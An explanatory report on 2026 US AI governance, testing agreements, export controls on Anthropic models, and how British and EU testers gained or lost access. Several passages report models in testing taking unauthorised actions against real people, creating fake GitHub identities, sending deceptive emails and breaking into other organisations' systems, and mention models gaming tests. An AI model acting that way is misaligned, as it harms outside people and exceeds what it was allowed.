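# How US AI governance affects regulators in other countries, and how rival frameworks compete for influence

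## Which bodies test advanced AI, and what is the American framework?

US AI governance is the mix of laws, presidential orders, contracts and voluntary promises that American authorities use to oversee artificial intelligence. Other governments follow it closely because a handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, make most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A ministry in Tokyo or London that wants to examine such a model before its release needs the cooperation of the developer, which works under American rules. Those rules are new. Between May and October 2026, the federal government signed testing agreements with three more companies, issued an executive order on frontier models, drew up a review framework that it chose not to publish, announced a pact with the industry's leaders and set up a new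 coordinating body.

### Testing, standards and enforcement

Testing AI models, writing technical standards and enforcing laws are separate jobs, though news reports often call any public body that deals with AI a regulator. Testers use structured tests called evaluations to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might record how far a model gets when asked to break into a practice computer network. Much of the skill lies in capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a careless test underestimates its abilities. A technical standard is an agreed written method or requirement, for example for running an evaluation and reporting its results. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Enforcing a law requires a regulator, a public body with legal power to demand information, impose duties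 or punish breaches.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several institutes now have other names. Most institutes have no power to block a model, and an alarming finding has legal consequences only if another authority acts on it.

| | Testing models | Writing standards | Enforcing law |
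|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI, in the Commerce Department; the National Security Agency for a classified cyber threshold | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and private standards bodies | Federal Trade Commission for consumer protection; Commerce Department for export controls; state attorneys general for state laws |
| Britain | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | British Standards Institution | Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and online safety; no general AI law |
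| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Japanese Industrial Standards Committee | Ministries and the data protection commission, under existing laws; the AI law of 2025 carries no fines |

The EU is unusual in having one office that both tests general-purpose models and enforces the rules on them. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is also presumed to have met the matching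 legal duty under the Act.

UK AISI has learned a good deal about American models without any legal power to require their developers to act on what it finds. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations that UK AISI ran in July 2026 on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers gave the models internet access and turned off key safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. For example, they created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to maintainers of real software projects. UK AISI published an account of what had happened and began building tighter controls for its test environment.

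### CAISI and its testing agreements

The American counterpart of UK AISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September summarises the order. From here on, CAISI refers to this body under any of its names.

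CAISI sits inside NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, which is not a regulator either. The Commerce Department created CAISI without an act of Congress, so an administration can easily rename or redirect it. Its place in the government has also become less clear. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics worry that political staff could soften findings that the industry dislikes, while others think closeness to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

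CAISI cannot compel developers to hand over their models, so it works by agreement. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, under President Joe Biden. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for joint research and pre-release access, which lets CAISI test models before they are released, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI can also continue testing after release.

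Another term allows developers to supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so testing the finished product mostly measures how well the refusals hold. Someone who steals the model or gets around the refusals can use the capabilities they block, so national security testers want to measure those capabilities directly. Few outsiders can do this without the developer's help.

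The five companies include most of the leading American developers, though Meta appears in neither announcement. Each agreement is between CAISI and one company. This matters to allied governments because a foreign institute gains nothing from the agreements automatically and has to negotiate its own access.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, moved the centre of the American system away from CAISI. The law firm Taft called it the first order to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Trump's earlier AI orders had mostly dealt with deregulation and state AI rules.

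*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, assigns the work to three departments: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, they also had to produce a voluntary framework for giving the government access to such models.

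A developer preparing a strong model would follow roughly this procedure. The company asks the government whether its model crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA, and officials in the Department of War. If the model crosses the threshold, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The company then decides when to release the model more widely.

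Press accounts often simplify this timeline. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the 30 days as a window before public release, but under the order the window closes earlier, before the trusted partners get the model. The difference matters to anyone outside the American government who hopes to test early, because the partner stage is the only part of the procedure where an outsider could take part. The order does not define a trusted partner. It lists federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those whose access to security tools officials should make easier, but it mentions no allied government. The 30 days are also a maximum with no minimum, so a developer could offer a single day or none.

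The order mentions NIST only as one of the bodies that the three lead departments must consult, through the Secretary of Commerce. It does not list NIST among those the NSA director consults before designating a model. CAISI, which is part of NIST, therefore keeps its own agreements but has no guaranteed say over which models count as covered. This is awkward for foreign testing bodies, most of which are civilian and have built their working relations with CAISI. The NSA has close foreign partners, especially the intelligence agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but an AI safety institute in Japan or France has no comparable connection to it.

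The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI's agreements cover a wider range of capabilities and remain the main federal route for testing them.

The procedure is voluntary in law, but whether it is voluntary in practice is disputed. The order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But the government has other powers, and that same month it had placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. As Forlini recounted, this effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on their security. OpenAI then worked closely with the government before it released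 GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Taft advised clients that participation might become an industry norm. Anthropic's experience in June would give other companies good reason to take part, even though the order allows them to refuse.

### The unpublished framework of August

The voluntary framework was due at the start of August. On 4 August, officials reviewed a draft at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and the administration indicated that it had no plans to publish the document. Nolan wrote that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement, but Forlini, reporting that day, could not establish whether the text was final.

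Outsiders know the framework's contents only from unnamed sources and press reports, which Nolan gathered, so the details deserve some caution. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state of the art" and present a "national security risk", but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies are expected to submit a model as close to launch-ready as possible. A mixed group of administration officials conducts the review, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees face limits on using it. If the report of limits on employees is accurate, the framework goes further than most earlier proposals, which largely overlooked how companies use unreleased models internally.

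The framework seems to exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. Nolan noted that, oddly, this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Smaller American developers of open models also see a commercial danger, since customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

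People with different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the use of secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger regulation, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants less regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" forming in secret. Keeping the cyber benchmark secret is plausibly justified, because developers could train a model to do badly on a test they had seen, and attackers could learn from it which abilities the government fears. These reasons apply less clearly to the procedure, meaning who may submit a model, who reviews it and for how long. A foreign government that wanted to make its procedure compatible with Washington's would need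 those details.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the public mood had soured, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary pact with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company undertook to put internal controls in place, have an independent external auditor check whether they work, and have a board committee read the auditors' reports. The signatories added that it might make sense, over time,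 to turn these steps into law.

This approach is evidently modeled on corporate auditing. Such auditors check whether a company follows its own procedures, whereas CAISI measures what a model can do. A company with weak procedures could pass every audit and still release a dangerous model. In the steps that Rugaber and colleagues listed, the auditors answer to the company's own board, and government testers have no role. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

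Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported on the day of the accord that its enforcement was unclear, and on 8 November ABC News carried a report that the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord gives Pascal's view some support, since its signatories acknowledged that the same steps might one day belong in law.

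On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes these three and Clayton as the leadership team. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

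In its November story, ABC News carried a White House statement that Trump had formally established the Force. The Force has a duty to coordinate and to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, but the announcement gives it no new legal powers. Its membership continues the shift that began in June, with seats for intelligence, defence and the Treasury. None of the people named comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

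### State laws and federal bills

State law constrains developers more than any of these federal measures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Trump administration has resisted such state rules, and an earlier order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court.

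Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) identifies three major proposals in Congress on frontier models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None was law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, which would reverse the shift towards the security agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Until a bill passes, foreign governments will find a legal counterpart on frontier AI more easily in the state governments of California and New York than in the federal government.

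### What "US-led" can mean

Officials and commentators often describe the governance of frontier AI as US-led, which can mean different things. The simplest meaning is that American companies build the models everyone wants to test. For example, both models UK AISI evaluated in July were American. This kind of leadership depends on a commercial and technical lead, and it would shrink if Chinese open-weight models caught up, because any institute can download and test those without permission.

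A different claim is that other countries copy American methods, such as the way CAISI designs an evaluation or the terms NIST uses for risk. Such copying depends more on publication than on market share. NIST has long published its guidance for anyone to adopt, but nobody abroad can adopt a classified threshold or an unpublished framework. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on particular systems.

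"The American framework" can also mean the US government's role in calling international meetings, setting the agenda and bringing other states along. In November 2024 it hosted the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten national and EU testing bodies. This role requires diplomatic attention and stable staff, which a country can lose even while its companies thrive.

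Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another. When the AI Office in Brussels demands documents from OpenAI, this confirms that an American company leads the market. But the office is acting under a European law that is not based on American methods, and it did not need an invitation from Washington.

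## Why does testing abroad depend on decisions made in Washington?

Suppose UK AISI wants to know whether a new American model can break into a company's network. It would want access some weeks before the model goes on sale, while its findings could still delay the launch, and preferably with some of the safeguards switched off so they don't interfere with the tests. Only the developer can arrange that, because a closed model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer is based in the United States and sells to American agencies, so it has good reason to listen if officials in Washington ask it to refuse. If they order it to refuse, American law can punish it for disobeying.

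Britain has no legal grounds to contest this. The leading developers let UK AISI test their models voluntarily, and they can stop at any time. The dependence is much weaker for open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi, but in mid-2026 closed models were still better at the hardest kinds of hacking.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of dependence in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article about banking and the internet. They argued that newcomers to international networks tend to join where others already are, so most of the traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, or cut others off from the hub, which they called the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples was SWIFT, the messaging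 service banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

According to Farrell and Newman, a state can exploit a hub on its soil only if it has laws and agencies that can direct the company running it. For frontier models, the United States has these in its export controls, which it used in June 2026 to cut foreigners off from two models. The panopticon effect is easier to overlook. American officials often see new models before allied officials do, and a developer's records show how customers around the world use its products.

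The theory does not fit this case perfectly. Farrell and Newman focused mostly on states that use a hub to coerce others, and there is no sign that Washington wanted a concession from Britain or the EU in June. This hub's position is also less secure than SWIFT's. Banks find SWIFT hard to leave because all the other banks use it, whereas people choose a model mainly for its quality, and many would switch to an equally good rival.

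### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic set the first restrictions itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model publicly. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* links the decision to concern about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to a closed group of partners, called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix such flaws before attackers exploited them. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) reports that the group at first included only American participants, which frustrated foreign diplomats.

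UK AISI was an exception, as it tested the preview and published its results that month. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent months negotiating for access. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would let more organisations, including European ones, use Mythos.

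A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers.

In a letter received on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

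Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners, though the government had not told it to, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. British testers would have lost the models even if Americans had kept them. But cutting off American customers meant the order caused problems for Washington as well as for foreigners. A developer that had since built nationality checks could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans.

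It is also unclear how much the order had to do with security. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was a legal campaign against one company or extreme caution about national security. The first possibility is perhaps more worrying for a foreign institute, which could do everything Washington asked and still lose access to a model because of a quarrel over military contracts.

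The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders thought Trump was more likely to drop the restriction for everyone than to exempt particular countries. G7 leaders met Trump and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at their summit in France that week but reached no conclusion on the order. In this case, Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States and its record of testing American models did not get it better treatment than any other country.

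Export lawyers doubted that the order was lawful. People use these models over the internet, so no copy leaves the United States, and export rules may not cover remote use. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of waiting for a court to rule. Most companies would probably do the same, so an order with a weak legal basis can still cut off foreign testers until the talks end.

### How access came back

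The talks lasted two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still coordinating with the government on their access. UK AISI, at least, was testing Mythos 5 again in July.

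In return, Anthropic accepted terms that covered much more than the flaw. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic also promised designated US government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It offered them staff, computing power and advance copies of its reports on how people misuse its models. These reports cover users worldwide, so the settlement, which resolved a dispute about cutting off foreign users, also gave American officials a better view of what those users do. Anthropic made no comparable promise to allied institutes.

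On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages.

In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the partners who get their strongest cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported this alongside a denial from a White House official, who said that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that had just watched a competitor lose its two best products for more than two weeks might well submit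 its list of partners without any legal duty to do so.

### Mythos 5.1 and the autumn requests

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to approved Glasswing partners. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let UK AISI test the model first. According to the newspaper, no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic's own assessment of the model cited tests by METR, an evaluation group in California.

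ENISA began testing Mythos 5 that same month, after talks that had started in the spring or early summer. By then Anthropic had a newer model, which ENISA did not have access to.

Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left UK AISI out. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. British officials suspected that the company was following the administration's wishes. But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only days earlier, as a government spokesperson told IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). So at the start of September, there was apparently no blanket ban on sharing new American models with Britain.

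On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is consistent with the earlier British tests only if American testers had gone first each time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

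Unlike the order in June, this was a request, and the companies could have refused it. The request makes it more likely that Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 to please officials. But the company declined to comment, and a request that became public in late September does not prove why it held the model back three weeks earlier. Who made the decision matters to Britain because ministers could offer Anthropic something, such as better security at the test site, if the choice was the company's, but needed to talk to the White House if it was the government's.

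They did talk to the White House, this time successfully, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access and said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he answered that a country relying on someone else's technology must "be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

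Narayan has good reason for caution. Over six months, Britain had access, lost it, regained it, missed one model, faced a wider hold on new ones, and then got the hold lifted. Neither British law nor UK AISI's duties changed in that time. Lobbying failed in June and succeeded in October. The reason may be that in June Britain wanted an exception to an order about a specific security concern, while in October it was asking the White House to withdraw a request for delay.

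### What can European law obtain?

The EU has a legal right to request information from AI developers, which Britain lacks. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Before sending one, the Commission's AI Office can hold less formal talks, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

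Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code, through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access, within the limits described earlier.

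*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these powers with the American executive order of June. Both let a government look inside a model, but the European powers have a published legal basis, while the American procedure depends on a classified threshold. A developer can read Article 92 to work out what the AI Office may ask of it, and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

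By early December these powers had been enforceable for only four months. The Act does not require the Commission to announce each request, so the public could learn of their first use long afterward. ENISA, a separate agency that lacks the AI Office's powers, got Mythos 5 for its test by negotiating.

Article 92 is also a poor tool for testing models before release. The Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, so a developer that sells nothing in Europe has no duties to the AI Office. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations when it launched, so the Commission would have struggled to argue that it was on the European market. The Commission would have had a stronger case with Mythos 5, because Anthropic was selling the same underlying model in Europe under the name Fable 5.

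A company caught between a European demand and an American ban would compare the penalties. For a developer with worldwide turnover of €50 billion a year, the largest fine the Commission could impose for refusing access would be 3 percent of that, or €1.5 billion, which is a large sum but one the company could survive. Under the American Export Control Reform Act of 2018, people who wilfully break export controls face up to 20 years in prison, and the government can also revoke a company's right to export. Few executives would risk prison to save their employer a fine. The company could also cite the American order in its defence, because the AI Act requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate.

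So a fine cannot obtain the model while such an order stands. The Commission could go further and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, but the American order would already have cut off Europeans' access to it. The threat of a fine works better on a company that is free to comply but prefers not to. It might also get a developer to hand over documents during a dispute. The June 2026 order suspended access to two models and, as Anthropic described it, did not mention written risk assessments. A broader order could cover those too, since American export rules extend to technical information. A developer facing a large fine in Brussels would also have a strong reason to press Washington for an exception.

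Companies could also promise to resist orders to suspend service. Microsoft, for example, has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A similar promise from a model developer might be more useful to ENISA than Article 92, although a lawsuit takes months and a model can be out of date by then.

The legal powers may make voluntary cooperation harder. Hurel observed that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. If a testing body can also fine a company, what the company shows it in confidence might become evidence. UK AISI cannot fine anyone, and it was testing Mythos Preview in April while EU bodies waited. One case does not prove much, since UK AISI also had more experience and better connections with the developers. But a government designing a new institute would have to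 choose, at least in part, between legal powers and voluntary cooperation.

### The American security case

The American official who explained the September request to Politico said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. If it finds a flaw in a program that American hospitals use, the hospitals need time to fix it. Until they do, each additional organisation with access is another place from which a spy or criminal might steal the findings or the model.

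The best evidence that these abilities are real is UK AISI's April test of Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It later called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its strongest models yet for cyber work. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic alone was to blame for the June order, because it had kept describing its product as a weapon and a government had finally believed it.

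Foreign testing adds some risk. The 19 unauthorised actions in July began in UK AISI's test environment, and an American official could reasonably question whether adding test sites in more countries is wise. But this is a weak reason to prefer American testers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported similar accidents in tests of their own models.

The evidence for the June order is much thinner. Anthropic tested other models and found that several older and weaker ones could produce the same results as the reported flaw, without anyone having to exploit a flaw. One was Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so other experts could repeat the comparison. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after an update and agreed that they were extremely strong. More than 80 cybersecurity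 leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that they made it harder to find and fix flaws. If a hostile state could get the same help from Kimi, cutting off London and Brussels did little for American security.

The September policy is easier to defend because it asked allies to wait rather than excluding them permanently. How much testing time they would have lost depends on the timetable. If the American review took three days and the launch was a month away, UK AISI would lose almost none. But if the review took 30 days, the maximum under the June executive order, and the company launched immediately afterward, UK AISI would have no time to test before release, even though nobody had refused it access.

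Security may not be the only motive. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a group of foreign institutes that rely on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come" and thought that no serious British strategy could rely on UK AISI beyond the next two years. The October reversal shows that the administration had not settled on a course, though it does not refute his view.

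### The objection that restriction drives allies away

Cameron Kerry, whose account of Glasswing appears above, was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked secret files on American surveillance. A leaked slide about the PRISM programme showed the logos of American internet companies. President Barack Obama then assured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign governments and customers began looking for alternatives to American services, and the EU's top court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Kerry thinks the June order repeated the mistake by treating allies as adversaries. Farrell and Newman also used PRISM as an example of the panopticon effect, so the two episodes show that both ways of using a hub can provoke the same kind of resentment.

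Some of Trump's supporters shared the worry. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models risked undermining the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. The administration had also been running a programme to export American AI, from chips to models, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on foreign users. Ball pointed out that the government favoured selling advanced chips to China while keeping the British from using American models.

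Allied leaders complained about the cutoff. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared it to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure. Kerry counted 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. Many of those projects must have begun before June, so the count shows how widespread the desire for independence is but gives little evidence of how much the order increased it.

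Allies' actions in the following months fit the objection less well. Britain lobbied to get the American models back, and ENISA kept negotiating until it could test one. Similarly, after the Snowden leaks, Europeans distrusted American technology companies and sued them, but kept buying most of their cloud computing from them. Kerry's precedent is therefore better evidence for lasting distrust and legal trouble than for allies leaving. They may leave more readily this time, because free Chinese models offer an alternative that did not exist in 2013. Hurel noted that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

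Shutting out allied testers could also hurt the United States more directly. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, each model withheld from UK AISI goes unexamined by some of the most experienced testers in any government, and American officials know less about a product that their own hospitals and banks will soon use.

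## How does a change of leadership at the American body affect allied institutes?

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. CAISI had then been without a permanent director for about two months. A director who knew the British testers and valued their work might have argued against the request, so allied institutes have some reason to care who runs CAISI. But no director since early 2025 has lasted long, and people above the director made the decisions that affected allies most in 2026.

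### Directors and mandates since 2024

In February 2024, the Commerce Department announced Elizabeth Kelly as the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Kelly had advised President Biden on economic policy and helped write his 2023 executive order on AI safety, according to Whitford's *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* (2025). In April 2024, Raimondo added Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety, in charge of testing advanced models. Mark Latonero became head of international engagement, a job that Werner's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described as bringing American work into line with international standards.

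Under Kelly, the institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, it also tested a model jointly with UK AISI before the model's release. During the same period, the Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's founding meeting. Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and Dastin reported for Reuters that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear. Later that month, after reports of cuts at NIST, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute was "effectively done for".

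In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the body would stay inside the agency. CAISI would keep much of the institute's work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this as the old mission under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

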